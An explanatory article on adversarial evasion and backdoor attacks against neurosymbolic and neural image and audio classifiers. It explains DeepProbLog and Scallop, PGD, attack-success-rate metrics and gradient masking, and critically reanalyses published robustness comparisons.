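# Adversarial attacks on neurosymbolic and neural image and audio classifiers

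## What is a neurosymbolic classifier, and where can an attacker reach it?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a sound recording, to one of a fixed set of classes. Most image and audio classifiers are neural networks, which perform many steps of simple arithmetic using numbers, called weights, learned from labelled examples. A neurosymbolic classifier combines a neural network with explicit rules written by people, such as the rules of addition or a table of the leaf shape of each plant species. The classifier can use these rules during training, while computing its answer, or afterwards to check its output.

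A person who makes a change to an image that is too small to notice can often cause a neural network to misclassify it, and a person who tampers with the training data can plant errors that the attacker can trigger. Both are adversarial attacks. Explicit rules might make these attacks harder, and two studies test this. *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* (Richards, Yaros and colleagues, 2025) compares neurosymbolic classifiers with ordinary networks on image and speech tasks. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (Corallo, Conti and colleagues, 2026) makes the same comparison for tampered training data.

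### Adding two digits

*Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2019) describes a programming language, DeepProbLog, in which a classifier that adds two handwritten digits takes two lines. The first line declares a network that turns an image into ten probabilities, one for each digit. The second line states the rule that two images add up to Z if the first shows N1, the second shows N2, and Z is N1 + N2. The training data are pairs of images labeled only with their sums.

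The digits in this example are concepts, meaning named intermediate properties that the network predicts and the rules use. The fixed program that turns them into an answer is the symbolic layer. Write $x$ for the input, $z$ for one complete assignment of concepts (here, a pair of digits) and $y$ for the answer. Then

$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_{z} p(z\mid x)\cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{the rules derive } y \text{ from } z]$$

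where the last factor is 1 if the rules lead from $z$ to $y$ and 0 if they do not. In words: go through every pair of digits, keep the pairs with the right sum, and add up their probabilities.

Suppose only the digits 0, 1 and 2 exist. The first image shows a 0, and the network assigns the three digits, in that order, probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The second shows a 1 and gets 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. (The probabilities for 0 and 1 come from an illustration by Manhaeve and colleagues; those for 2 make each set sum to 1.) The network processes each image separately, so the probability of a pair of digits is the product of their individual probabilities.

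| Sum | Pairs that give it | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0,0) | 0.16 |
| 1 | (0,1), (1,0) | 0.48 + 0.02 = 0.50 |
| 2 | (0,2), (1,1), (2,0) | 0.16 + 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.24 |
| 3 | (1,2), (2,1) | 0.02 + 0.06 = 0.08 |
| 4 | (2,2) | 0.02 |

The classifier answers 1, which is correct.

An ordinary network for the same task has to learn the addition as well. Richards and colleagues built both versions on one backbone, the part of the network that processes the pixels. In the neural version, the backbone turns the images into lists of 1,024 numbers, and two more learned layers map these to one of the possible sums (19 for two digits from 0 to 9). The 1,024 numbers have no assigned meaning, and the network can learn that 3 + 5 and 7 + 1 belong to the same class only from the training examples. In the neurosymbolic version, the addition program replaces the two learned layers. Corallo and colleagues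 likewise built two versions with a shared image encoder and different final stages.

This design is fair, but the two backbones share only an architecture, not their trained weights, because the training signal reaches them by different routes. A difference in robustness can therefore come from what the backbone learned when trained with the rules, as well as from how the rules change a prediction.

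### How gradients pass through the rules

Training relies on gradients: for each weight, the gradient gives the amount by which the error would change if the weight rose slightly. Ordinary program code has no useful gradient, since a result such as "the sum is 1" is either true or false. DeepProbLog avoids the problem by compiling the rules into a circuit of arithmetic operations, in which "and" becomes multiplication and "or" becomes addition. In the small example, with $p$ for the first image and $q$ for the second,

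$$P(\text{sum}=1)=p_0q_1+p_1q_0$$

The derivative with respect to $q_1$ is $p_0$, or 0.8. With respect to $q_0$ it is 0.1, and with respect to $q_2$ it is zero. The chain rule then carries the signal on to any weight $\theta$ in the network. For the second image, with $L$ for the loss (the measure of error),

$$\frac{dL}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial P(y)}\sum_i \frac{\partial P(y)}{\partial q_i}\,\frac{\partial q_i}{\partial \theta}$$

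If the pair's label is 1, training pushes the network eight times as strongly toward "the second image is a 1" as toward "the second image is a 0". Over many pairs, the network learns to recognise single digits even though none of the labels identifies an individual digit.

DeepProbLog takes every derivation into account, and the number of derivations grows quickly. Five digits allow 100,000 combinations, of which 6,000 add up to 22. *Scallop* (Li, Huang and Naik, 2023) presents a language that keeps only the $k$ most probable proofs of each answer. A proof is a set of facts from which the rules derive the answer. With $k=1$, the sum 1 in the example gets 0.48 instead of 0.50, the sum 2 gets 0.16 instead of 0.24, and the five scores no longer add up to one. Setting $k=3$ keeps every proof, because no sum in the example has more than three. Li and colleagues report that $k=3$ is usually a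 good choice for both running time and learning. The proofs that Scallop drops also contribute no gradient, which matters to an attacker who relies on gradients.

In one of the two comparative studies, Richards and colleagues chose Scallop because methods with full coverage become too slow as the number of possible solutions grows. They varied $k$ between 1 and 20. In the other, Corallo and colleagues used DeepProbLog.

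### Three places for rules

In DeepProbLog and Scallop, the rules are on the inference path, so every prediction goes through them. Besides digits, Richards and colleagues used other concepts: the shape, margin and texture of leaves, and, for spoken words, a sequence of up to six phonemes, the units of sound that distinguish one word from another.

Rules can instead enter as a penalty in the training loss. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, start from a constraint $\alpha$ on the network's outputs and penalise the negative logarithm of the probability that the outputs satisfy it:

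$$L_s(\alpha,p)\;\propto\;-\log \sum_{z\,\models\,\alpha}\;\prod_{i:\,z_i=1}p_i\prod_{i:\,z_i=0}(1-p_i)$$

The sum runs over all true-or-false assignments $z$ that satisfy $\alpha$, so it has the same form as the sum in the addition example. Training minimises the usual loss plus this one multiplied by a chosen weight $w$. If the constraint is that exactly one of three outputs is true, outputs of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 satisfy it with probability 0.684, for a penalty of 0.38, while outputs of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 have a penalty of 0.74. The penalty measures only consistency with the constraint, so outputs of 0, 1 and 0 have a penalty of zero even when that confident prediction is the wrong digit.

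Xu and colleagues intended the penalty for a different use, learning from unlabelled images. With 100 labelled digits and the rest unlabelled, it raised accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%.

Logic Tensor Networks work similarly but use degrees of truth instead of probabilities. *Logic Tensor Networks* (Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2020) gives every statement a truth value between 0 and 1 and each logical connective an arithmetic counterpart. "Not $a$" becomes $1-a$, "$a$ and $b$" becomes $ab$, and "if $a$ then $b$" becomes $1-a+ab$. For example, if the network gives "nine" 0.9 and "eight" 0.8, the rule that an image of a nine is not an eight has a truth value of 0.28. If "eight" is 0.1 instead, the rule's truth value rises to 0.91. Training minimises one minus the combined truth value of all the rules.

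*A Semantic Framework for Neuro-Symbolic Computing* (2022) uses the term semantic regularization for methods that penalize a network during training for breaking rules, and contrasts them with attempts to encode a body of knowledge in a network exactly. The difference matters under attack because the penalty applies only during training. Unless the rules are also enforced at test time, the result is an ordinary network with somewhat different weights, and nothing in it stops an altered image from producing an output that breaks the rules.

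The remaining option is to check the finished output. Logic Tensor Networks, by Badreddine and colleagues, let a user query the truth value of a formula on an input from outside the training data. A system could use this to decline to answer when the value falls below a threshold. For example, a classifier could read a whole written calculation, such as "2 + 1 = 3", and reject any reading in which the arithmetic is wrong. It would reject the input if an attacker changed only the 1 to a 2, but accept it if the attacker also changed the 3 to a 4, because "2 + 2 = 4" is correct.

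### Evasion attacks

An evasion attack alters an input to a classifier after training. The attacker works within a perturbation budget, the largest change allowed, which is usually a limit $\varepsilon$ on the change to each pixel or audio sample (an $L_\infty$ budget). For the digit tasks, Richards and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.03 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), so each pixel can change by up to about 8 of 255 grey levels.

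The standard method is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write as

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big)$$

The attacker computes the loss for the correct label and finds, for each pixel, whether making it lighter or darker would increase that loss. The attacker then moves every pixel a small step $\alpha$ in that direction and returns any pixel that has left the budget to its limit. This correction is the projection $\Pi$, and $S$ is the set of allowed changes. The attacker repeats these steps, often 100 times or more. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$.

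Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the final losses were close together. They therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. The argument is empirical and depends on the gradients being informative.

PGD needs white-box access, meaning the attacker knows the whole classifier, including its weights. This access makes attacks much more effective. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to withstand attacks, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The network correctly classified 46% of the images under their strongest white-box attack, and 64% when the attacker prepared the images without access to the network.

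For a neurosymbolic classifier, white-box access should include the rules, and Richards and colleagues did include them. The attacker can use the same chain rule as in training, but to compute gradients with respect to the pixels instead of the weights. In the digit example, the factors are again 0.8 and 0.1, but now PGD changes the second image to lower $q_1$. Suppose the probabilities for that image end up at 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The probability of sum 1 then drops from 0.50 to 0.18, the probability of sum 2 rises to 0.52, and the classifier gives the wrong answer. The addition is still correct. The attacker didn't need to change the rules, because their inputs come from a network that can be manipulated through its pixels like any other. An attack on audio works the same way, by changing the samples until the phoneme probabilities change.

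### Backdoor attacks

A backdoor attack happens earlier, when the attacker poisons part of the training data so that a trigger, such as a small white square in the corner, later causes a wrong answer. In the version that Corallo and colleagues study, the attacker supplies some of the data, adds the trigger to a fraction of the images and replaces their labels. The attacker does not know the architecture or weights and cannot control the training procedure or edit the symbolic program. The attack succeeds if the classifier works normally on clean inputs, to avoid suspicion, and gives the attacker's chosen answer whenever the trigger appears.

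The labels in the addition task are sums, so the attacker cannot directly label a digit as a 2. But if 2 is the highest digit and every pair with a white square on both images is labeled 4, the label fits the rules only if both images show a 2. The gradient therefore pushes the network to read the square as a 2.

### Why rules might help, and why they might not

Neurosymbolic classifiers might be expected to be robust because their rules exclude some answers. If the second image is clean and the network recognises it with certainty as a 0, the sum can only be 0, 1 or 2, so an attacker who changes the first image cannot make the classifier answer 4. The learned final layers of an ordinary network impose no such limit. An attacker can also target those layers themselves, since small disturbances in the backbone's output can add up there in ways that fixed arithmetic does not permit.

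The opposing argument starts from the fact that the program has no independent access to the image. It computes with whatever probabilities it receives, so a wrong digit gives a wrong sum even when the logic is correct. Corallo and colleagues add that the interface between network and rules gives the attacker a new target. The concepts may also not mean what their names suggest, a failure known as a reasoning shortcut. The researchers also caution against relying on earlier evidence that neurosymbolic systems tolerate random noise, because an attacker, unlike random noise, searches for weak points.

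Both arguments are sound, but which one matters more depends on the rules and the attacker's goal. If the rules add the digits in five images, misreading exactly one digit always makes the sum wrong, so an attacker can target any of the five. But making the network misread a 7 as a 1 has no effect if the rules only count how many images show a 3 or a 4.

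## How is attack success measured, and when can two rates be compared?

Researchers usually measure an attack by its attack success rate (ASR), which is roughly the share of a classifier's correct answers that the attack makes incorrect. They calculate ASR in different ways, so two papers can report different rates for the same result.

### Three formulas

Richards and colleagues measure attack success by the relative loss of accuracy. They attack every test input and compare the clean accuracy $acc$, the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets right, with the accuracy under attack $acc_{adv}$, the share of all test inputs that it still gets right after the attack.

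$$\text{ASR}_{\text{rel}}=\frac{acc-acc_{adv}}{acc}$$

A classifier that drops from 80% to 20% has an ASR of 75%.

Corallo and colleagues follow individual inputs instead. In an untargeted attack, any wrong answer counts as a success. They take the inputs that the classifier gets right without the trigger and compute the share that it gets wrong with the trigger:

$$\text{ASR}_{u}=\frac{\#\{\text{right before, wrong after}\}}{\#\{\text{right before}\}}$$

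In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular answer $y_t$. Only inputs that end up as $y_t$ count as successes, and inputs whose correct answer is already $y_t$ drop out of the calculation:

$$\text{ASR}_{t}=\frac{\#\{\text{right before, correct answer}\neq y_t,\ \text{answer after}=y_t\}}{\#\{\text{right before, correct answer}\neq y_t\}}$$

The relative loss equals the untargeted ASR unless the attack corrects some of the classifier's mistakes. Suppose a classifier gets $C$ of $N$ inputs right, and the attack makes $B$ of those answers wrong but corrects $G$ wrong ones. Then $acc=C/N$ and $acc_{adv}=(C-B+G)/N$, so the relative loss is $(B-G)/C$, while the untargeted ASR is $B/C$. $G$ is zero if the attacker doesn't change misclassified inputs, and it should be close to zero under PGD, which moves each input away from its correct answer. It can be larger if the attacker prepared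 the images for a different classifier. Ibarra-Vazquez, Olague and colleagues (2021), in *Brain Programming is Immune to Adversarial Attacks*, report $acc_{adv}/acc$, which is one minus the relative loss, and note that this ratio can exceed 1, in which case the relative loss is negative.

For a backdoor, the three formulas can give three different results. Suppose a classifier is tested on 1,000 photos, 100 from each of ten classes, and gets 90% right in every class. If a trigger makes it always answer "cat", it will be right on the 100 cat photos and wrong on the other 900.

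- The relative loss is (0.9 − 0.1)/0.9, or 88.9%.
- The untargeted ASR is 810/900, or 90%, because 90 of the 900 correct answers were cats and stay correct.
- The targeted ASR is 810/810, or 100%.

Only the targeted ASR shows that the trigger works every time.

Richards and colleagues describe their measure as in line with Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*. But that paper's well-known 97% success rate refers to images that a network misclassified as specific targets, and the attack altered an average of 4.02% of the input features. An $L_\infty$ budget instead lets the attacker alter every pixel by a small amount. Success rates from the two papers therefore can't be compared directly.

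### Why the ASR needs the clean accuracy beside it

Rearranging the formula for relative loss gives the accuracy under attack:

$$acc_{adv}=acc\times(1-\text{ASR}_{\text{rel}})$$

The conversion matters whenever two classifiers differ in clean accuracy. Richards and colleagues trained both kinds of classifier on small subsets of CIFAR-10. The last column below is calculated from the averages in their table, so its values are approximate.

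| Training data used | Classifier | Clean accuracy | ASR | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Network | 0.411 | 0.704 | 12.2% |
| 5% | Neurosymbolic | 0.301 | 0.680 | 9.6% |
| 10% | Network | 0.501 | 0.822 | 8.9% |
| 10% | Neurosymbolic | 0.415 | 0.854 | 6.1% |
| 25% | Network | 0.588 | 0.939 | 3.6% |
| 25% | Neurosymbolic | 0.516 | 0.891 | 5.6% |

With 5% of the data, the neurosymbolic classifier has the lower ASR but is right less often under attack. Out of 1,000 photos, the network starts with 411 correct answers, loses about 289 and keeps 122. The neurosymbolic classifier starts with 301, loses about 205 and keeps 96. It loses a smaller share because it started with fewer correct answers, probably on easier photos. Photos that a classifier only just gets right are easy to attack, but a weaker classifier may already get them wrong, so they don't count towards its ASR.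 One remedy is to compute both rates on the photos that both classifiers get right before the attack.

However, neither ranking is firm. The two ASRs differ by only 0.024, but they vary by ±0.13 for the network and ±0.07 for the neurosymbolic classifier. Converting those ranges gives roughly 7% to 18% for the network and 8% to 12% for the neurosymbolic classifier. The example shows that the two measures can disagree, but not which classifier is more robust.

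Accuracy under attack can also mislead when reported alone. A program that answers "cat" to every photo is right on 10% of CIFAR-10 with or without an attack, so its ASR is zero. It is useless as a classifier, but its accuracy under attack is higher than that of the neurosymbolic classifier trained on 5% of the data. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes it as standard practice to report accuracy under attack together with clean accuracy.

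### What a fair comparison keeps the same

A researcher can attribute a difference in attack success rate (ASR) to the rules only if everything else is the same, including the backbone and the training data. The training data includes any concept labels, because a classifier trained on leaves labelled with both shape and species has more information than one trained on leaves labelled only with species. The attacks also need the same budget, number of steps and loss, since each affects how often an attack succeeds.

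Corallo and colleagues come close to this standard. Their two classifiers share the same encoder, training and test split, and training procedure. The researchers also repeated each experiment with five random seeds and reported the mean and standard deviation.

Richards and colleagues gave both classifiers in each pair the same backbone and describe training them on inputs paired with final answers. For speech, however, they trained the two with different losses. They used cross-entropy for the network, which depends only on the probability of the correct word. For the neurosymbolic classifier they used binary cross-entropy, which treats each of the 13 words as a separate yes-or-no question and so also penalises probability on the wrong words. A plausible reason is that Scallop's scores need not add up to one. But a difference in robustness on speech could come from the loss instead of the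 phonemes. The researchers also do not report which loss the attacker maximised. If each attack used the classifier's own training loss, the two speech classifiers faced different attacks.

The settings also differ between tasks:

| Task | Budget ($L_\infty$) | PGD steps |
|---|---|---|
| Digit addition and counting | 0.03 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 100 |
| Leaves | 0.007 | 200 |
| Pathfinder (are two dots joined by a line?) | 0.03 | 10 |
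| Spoken words | 0.001 | 200 |

Every attack on leaves succeeded at a budget of 0.03, so Richards and colleagues lowered the budget until the classifiers withstood some attacks. This was sensible, since a reader can't tell which classifier is more robust when both rates are 100%. But it means that the ASR for leaves can't be compared with the one for CIFAR-10, and that the size of the gap between the two classifiers' rates depends on the chosen budget. The gap is zero when the attacker can't change anything and when every attack succeeds. With one budget per task, a reader can't tell how large the gap is at other budgets, or whether the other classifier is more robust at some of them.

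Measured robustness can change considerably when models are tested across many settings. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a benchmark, MultiRobustBench, that tests 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. Against the worst attack, the models did worse than random guessing, even where their average results had improved.

On Pathfinder, Richards and colleagues stopped PGD after 10 steps because the neurosymbolic classifiers were slow to evaluate, but 10 steps may be too few. They don't report the step size. If it was 0.001, for example, the attack could change a pixel by at most 0.01, a third of the budget. The short attack probably makes the neurosymbolic classifiers look worse relative to the neural network, because a longer attack could raise the network's ASR of 71% by much more than theirs, which was already 97% to 99%.

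The main results, for classifiers trained on all the data, give one figure per classifier and no measure of spread. Given how much the ASR varied on 5% of CIFAR-10, a difference of a few percentage points in the main results is weak evidence that the classifiers really differ.

### How rules can mask gradients

If the gradients that PGD follows are zero or misleading, the attack can fail even though some images within the budget would fool the classifier. This is called gradient masking, and it makes a classifier look more robust than it is.

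Masking can only lower a measured ASR, because it makes PGD miss adversarial images that a better attack would find. So when two classifiers have different ASRs, the one with the lower ASR needs the closer check for masking. In the experiments by Richards and colleagues, the neurosymbolic classifier has the lower ASR on digits, and the ordinary network does on leaves, Pathfinder and speech.

Non-differentiable rules mask gradients most completely. If a program adds the most probable digits, lowering the probability of a correct digit from 0.9 to 0.8 doesn't change the sum, so PGD has no gradient to follow, even though a larger drop would make the sum wrong. DeepProbLog and Scallop avoid this particular problem because they calculate with probabilities.

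Very confident predictions can have the same effect. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a tiny gradient works as well as a large one, but a gradient of exactly zero gives it no direction to follow. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports this problem in image classifiers for voting ballots. After training, the classifiers often gave one of the two classes a probability of exactly 1, and for two of the networks the computed gradients were zero. The researchers traced the problem to rounding in computer arithmetic.

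In a neurosymbolic classifier, such rounding can also hide attacks that involve several images. Take the two-digit example again, with $p$ for the first image and $q$ for the second, and an attacker who wants the sum 2:

$$P(\text{sum}=2)=p_0q_2+p_1q_1+p_2q_0$$

The derivative with respect to $q_1$ is $p_1$. If the network assigns such a low probability to the first image being a 1 that $p_1$ rounds to zero, this derivative is also zero. The attacker then can't tell from the gradient that making both images look like a 1 would make the sum 2.

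Scallop's top-$k$ setting can have this effect without any rounding. With $k=1$, the term $p_1q_1$ drops out, so the derivative with respect to $q_1$ is 0 instead of 0.1. Li and colleagues also let users replace the top-$k$ method with others that calculate gradients differently. One family, max-min, uses the minimum for "and" and the maximum for "or". In the example, the score for the sum 1 is then

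$$\max\big(\min(0.8,\,0.6),\ \min(0.1,\,0.2)\big)=0.6$$

The 0.6 comes from the second image, so the gradient for the first image is zero. PGD would not change the first image, although lowering its 0.8 below 0.6 would also reduce the score.

Richards and colleagues tested whether the less probable proofs help an attacker by taking classifiers trained with $k=3$ and $k=5$ and setting $k=1$ at test time. On digit addition, the ASR fell from 6.6% to 6.2% and from 6.7% to 6.5%, respectively. This suggests that truncation makes little difference, but the test covers only a narrow range of $k$. These figures match their results for three images, and three digits can add up to 13 in 75 ways, so even $k=5$ drops most of the proofs. A stronger test would calculate the attacker's gradients from all 1,000 combinations of three digits and try the resulting images on the classifier with $k=3$.

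### Checks that expose masking

*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) lists common reasons why researchers overestimate a defence: masked gradients, too few attack steps, an unsuitable step size or loss, and too narrow a range of attacks. Several simple checks can reveal these problems.

| Check | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Increase the budget | The ASR falls, or stays below 100% however large the budget |
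| Increase the number of steps | The ASR keeps rising, so the original attack stopped too early |
| Change the attack loss | A different loss succeeds much more often |
| Transfer images made to fool another classifier | They work better than the white-box attack |
| Use a query-based attack, which needs only the classifier's outputs | It works better than PGD |

The budget check works because a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so a good attack can't become less successful as the budget grows. *Busting the Paper Ballot* found that the results of a refined version of PGD did not change steadily with the budget in a third network. A different loss solved the problem of zero gradients. It compares the network's raw scores before they are converted into probabilities, which avoids the rounding.

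AutoAttack, a package by Croce and Hein, combines several of these checks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists its four attacks. Two are versions of PGD called Auto-PGD. One uses cross-entropy, and the other targets particular wrong classes with a loss based on raw scores. FAB searches for a small change that moves the image across the boundary to another class. Square Attack tries random square-shaped changes and needs no gradients. The settings are fixed, so researchers can't weaken the test by choosing them badly. According to *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, many models that had seemed reliable did much worse under this stricter evaluation.

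However, AutoAttack was made for ordinary networks. Rules can interfere with three of its four attacks, because all but Square Attack rely on gradients. Its loss based on raw scores also needs adjusting, because a Scallop program outputs probabilities. Evaluating a neurosymbolic classifier therefore requires an adaptive attack, designed against the whole system, including its rules.

An adaptive attack on digit addition could be quite simple. The attacker picks one image, say a 7, chooses a wrong digit such as 1, and uses PGD on the network alone until it classifies the image as a 1. This makes the sum wrong without passing a gradient through the program. For the task of counting 3s and 4s, the attacker would choose a change that affects the count, such as turning a 3 into an 8. Gradient masking in the rules doesn't affect this attack, because the attacker uses the rules only to choose the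 target.

Richards and colleagues gave PGD access to the rules, but they report no attack of this kind, and no transfer attack, query-based attack or AutoAttack. Their result for leaves at 0.03 is reassuring, because all attacks succeeded at the larger budget. For digits, where the neurosymbolic classifiers did best, the paper reports results only at 0.03, a tenth of the budget Mądry and colleagues used on the same kind of handwritten digits.

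One result suggests that the neurosymbolic classifiers' advantage on digits is partly real. Richards and colleagues tested the classifiers on images with ordinary corruptions such as fog, rotation and blur. On the task of adding two digits, the network lost 37.8% of its accuracy, and the neurosymbolic classifiers lost 20.0% and 26.3%. Adding these corruptions doesn't require gradients, so gradient masking can't explain the difference. But the corruptions aren't designed to exploit a classifier's weak points, so this result can't replace a test with a stronger attack.

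*Auto-ART* describes masking detection as a problem that is still evolving, with no single method that works across deterministic systems, systems with random components, and systems that combine several types of input.

### The claim that brain programming is immune

The title of the 2021 paper by Ibarra-Vazquez and colleagues makes an unusually strong claim for a symbolic method, brain programming. This method uses evolutionary search to build an image classifier from mathematical operations instead of training a neural network. It is not neurosymbolic, but the case illustrates how the choice of attack can make a classifier seem robust.

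The claim developed from earlier work on art. *A Deep Genetic Programming based Methodology for Art Media Classification* (2020) compared brain programming with AlexNet, a neural network, on two databases of artworks. It examined whether attacks transfer and concluded that brain programming kept its performance.

Ibarra-Vazquez and colleagues also relied mainly on transfer. They computed the fast gradient sign method images and the adversarial patches against neural networks, then tested both on the evolved programs. The changes followed the networks' gradients, so there was little reason to expect them to exploit the weak points of a program that processes images differently. Attacks weaken even when they are transferred between neural networks.

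One attack appears to have targeted the symbolic classifier directly. It changed 10,000 pixels in each of 100 images, using an evolutionary search with 50 candidates over 30 generations, or about 1,500 attempts per image. The search has to choose a position and a colour for each pixel, so 1,500 attempts cover very little of what an attacker could do. A failed search of this size is therefore weak evidence that no successful change exists.

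The experiments show only that images designed to fool certain neural networks did not fool brain programming. A test of immunity would have to attack the evolved programs. These programs use rounding and thresholds, so the gradients PGD uses would often be zero. An attacker could replace those operations with smooth approximations while computing gradients, then test the altered images on the original program. The attacker could also use a query-based method such as Square Attack, with far more attempts per image. A later paper, *Adversarial Attacks Assessment of Salient Object Detection Via Symbolic Learning*, extends the claim of immunity to finding the most prominent object in an image and states that symbolic learning can withstand even the most intense perturbations. That claim also depends on whether the attacks targeted the symbolic program or a neural network.

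## On which image tasks does a symbolic layer lower the attack success rate?

When Richards and colleagues replaced a network's final layers with a program, attacks succeeded less often on tasks that involve adding or counting handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, the change made almost no difference, and on photographs of leaves, attacks succeeded more often against the neurosymbolic classifiers.

### Adding and counting digits

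Each input is a group of two, three or five images of handwritten digits from MNIST. In one task the classifier gives the sum of the digits, and in the other it counts the images that show a 3 or a 4. The neural and neurosymbolic classifiers have the same small convolutional backbone. The neurosymbolic versions use Scallop and keep either three or five proofs per answer ($k=3$ or $k=5$). The attack is PGD with a budget of 0.03.

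The accuracies under attack below follow from the clean accuracy and the ASR.

| Images | Classifier | Sum: clean accuracy | Sum: ASR | Sum: accuracy under attack | Count: clean accuracy | Count: ASR | Count: accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Network | 98.4% | 8.0% | 90.5% | 99.4% | 5.4% | 94.0% |
| 2 | Neurosymbolic, k=3 | 98.6% | 4.5% | 94.2% | 99.3% | 3.2% | 96.1% |
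| 2 | Neurosymbolic, k=5 | 98.6% | 4.9% | 93.8% | 99.3% | 3.6% | 95.7% |
| 3 | Network | 97.5% | 18.1% | 79.9% | 98.8% | 10.0% | 88.9% |
| 3 | Neurosymbolic, k=3 | 97.8% | 6.6% | 91.3% | 98.7% | 4.5% | 94.3% |
| 3 | Neurosymbolic, k=5 | 97.8% | 6.7% | 91.2% | 98.9% | 5.0% | 94.0% |
| 5 | Network | 28.3% | 99.1% | 0.3% | 97.5% | 31.4% | 66.9% |
| 5 | Neurosymbolic, k=3 | 96.3% | 10.4% | 86.3% | 98.1% | 9.0% | 89.3% |
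| 5 | Neurosymbolic, k=5 | 96.8% | 11.3% | 85.9% | 98.5% | 7.1% | 91.5% |

The largest gap in the table, 99.1% against 10.4% for the sum of five digits, is also the least informative, because the network was right on only 28.3% of the groups before the attack. Removing those few correct answers reveals little about how robust a working network would be. Five digits have 46 possible sums, and some are very rare. For example, only one combination of digits adds up to 0. The network saw few examples of the extreme sums and never learned to add five digits reliably.

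Counting is a fairer test because a group of five images has only six possible counts, and all three classifiers are right on 97.5% to 98.5% of the clean groups. The attack still succeeds on 31.4% of the network's correct answers, compared with 9.0% and 7.1% for the neurosymbolic classifiers. Out of 1,000 groups, the network's correct answers fall from 975 to 669, and those of the neurosymbolic classifier with $k=3$ fall from 981 to 893. Richards and colleagues also prefer this comparison, because much of the earlier literature compares neurosymbolic systems that can do a task with networks that can't.

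In both tasks, the gap widens as the number of images grows. On counting, the network's ASR is 1.7 times the $k=3$ classifier's with two images, 2.2 times with three and 3.5 times with five.

### Why the gap grows with the number of images

Richards and colleagues attribute the growing gap to the network's learned final layers, which must perform a more complicated operation as the number of images rises. A simple calculation, which they do not make, helps test this explanation.

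Suppose that the attack makes the classifier misread each digit with probability $q$, independently of the other digits, and that one misread digit spoils the sum. The sum then survives only if all $n$ digits do:

$$\text{ASR}=1-(1-q)^n$$

Two errors could cancel, as when the classifier reads a 3 as a 4 and an 8 as a 7, but this is rare when $q$ is small. Independence is a reasonable assumption because the budget applies to each pixel, so attacking one digit doesn't reduce the budget for attacking the next.

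For the neurosymbolic classifier with $k=3$, the attack success rate (ASR) on two images is 4.5%, which gives $q=2.3\%$. The formula then predicts the ASR for three and five images. It also works for counting if $q$ stands for the probability that the attack changes whether an image counts as a 3 or a 4.

| Task | Classifier | Two images (used for the fit) | Three images: predicted | Three images: measured | Five images: predicted | Five images: measured |
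|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Neurosymbolic, k=3 | 4.5% | 6.7% | 6.6% | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| Sum | Network | 8.0% | 11.8% | 18.1% | 18.8% | 99.1% |
| Count | Neurosymbolic, k=3 | 3.2% | 4.8% | 4.5% | 7.8% | 9.0% |
| Count | Network | 5.4% | 8.0% | 10.0% | 13.0% | 31.4% |

The predictions for the neurosymbolic classifier are all within 1.2 percentage points. The largest miss is for counting with five images, where the $k=5$ classifier's 7.1% falls on the other side of the prediction. The network's ASR is always higher than predicted, and is more than twice the predicted rate for counting with five images.

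The network does much worse than predicted only under attack, which suggests that the cause is not simply a general difficulty with handling five images. Without an attack, the same reasoning predicts an accuracy of 98.5% on the five-image counting task, and the network reaches 97.5%. Under ordinary corruptions such as fog and blur, the network is predicted to lose 23.6% of its accuracy, and it loses 27.8%. The attacker may be finding small changes to several images that together mislead the final layers, even though no single change would make a digit look like another. Fog and blur would rarely produce such a combination by chance.

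A program that adds digits limits this kind of amplification, and Chen and Zhao (2025) prove a bound on it in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*. Their classifiers predict several concepts from an image and combine them using a probabilistic circuit, which gives the probability of each class for every combination of concepts. Addition is the special case in which each combination of digits leads to one sum with probability 1.

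Chen and Zhao measure change with the total variation distance $d$, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Write $x$ for the original input, $\tilde{x}$ for the attacked one, $Y$ for the answer and $A_1,\dots,A_K$ for the concepts. If the classifier treats the concepts as independent given the image, then

$$d\big(P(Y\mid x),\,P(Y\mid \tilde{x})\big)\;\le\;\sum_{k=1}^{K} d\big(P(A_k\mid x),\,P(A_k\mid \tilde{x})\big)$$

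This is because the circuit divides the probability of each combination of concepts among the answers, so an attacker who moves some probability from one combination to another can't move more than that amount between answers.

In the small example with the digits 0, 1 and 2, the attack changed the second image's probabilities from 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 to 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, a distance of 0.4. The probabilities of the five sums moved by a distance of 0.32, which is within the bound. An ordinary network's final layers have no such built-in bound, because large weights can turn a small change in their inputs into a large change in the answer.

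The bound does not measure how easily an attacker can change the digits themselves. If three digits each move by 0.4, the bound is 1.2, which is uninformative because the distance can never exceed 1. The bound also does not apply exactly to Scallop, whose scores may not add up to one after it drops some proofs.

The calculation and the theorem make it plausible that fixed addition helps by passing on errors without amplifying them, but they don't prove that this caused the gap. The formula can be checked against only two points for each classifier and task, and Richards and colleagues give no spread for these results. A neurosymbolic classifier whose gradients partly hid its weak points would also have a low $q$, and its errors could combine in the same way.

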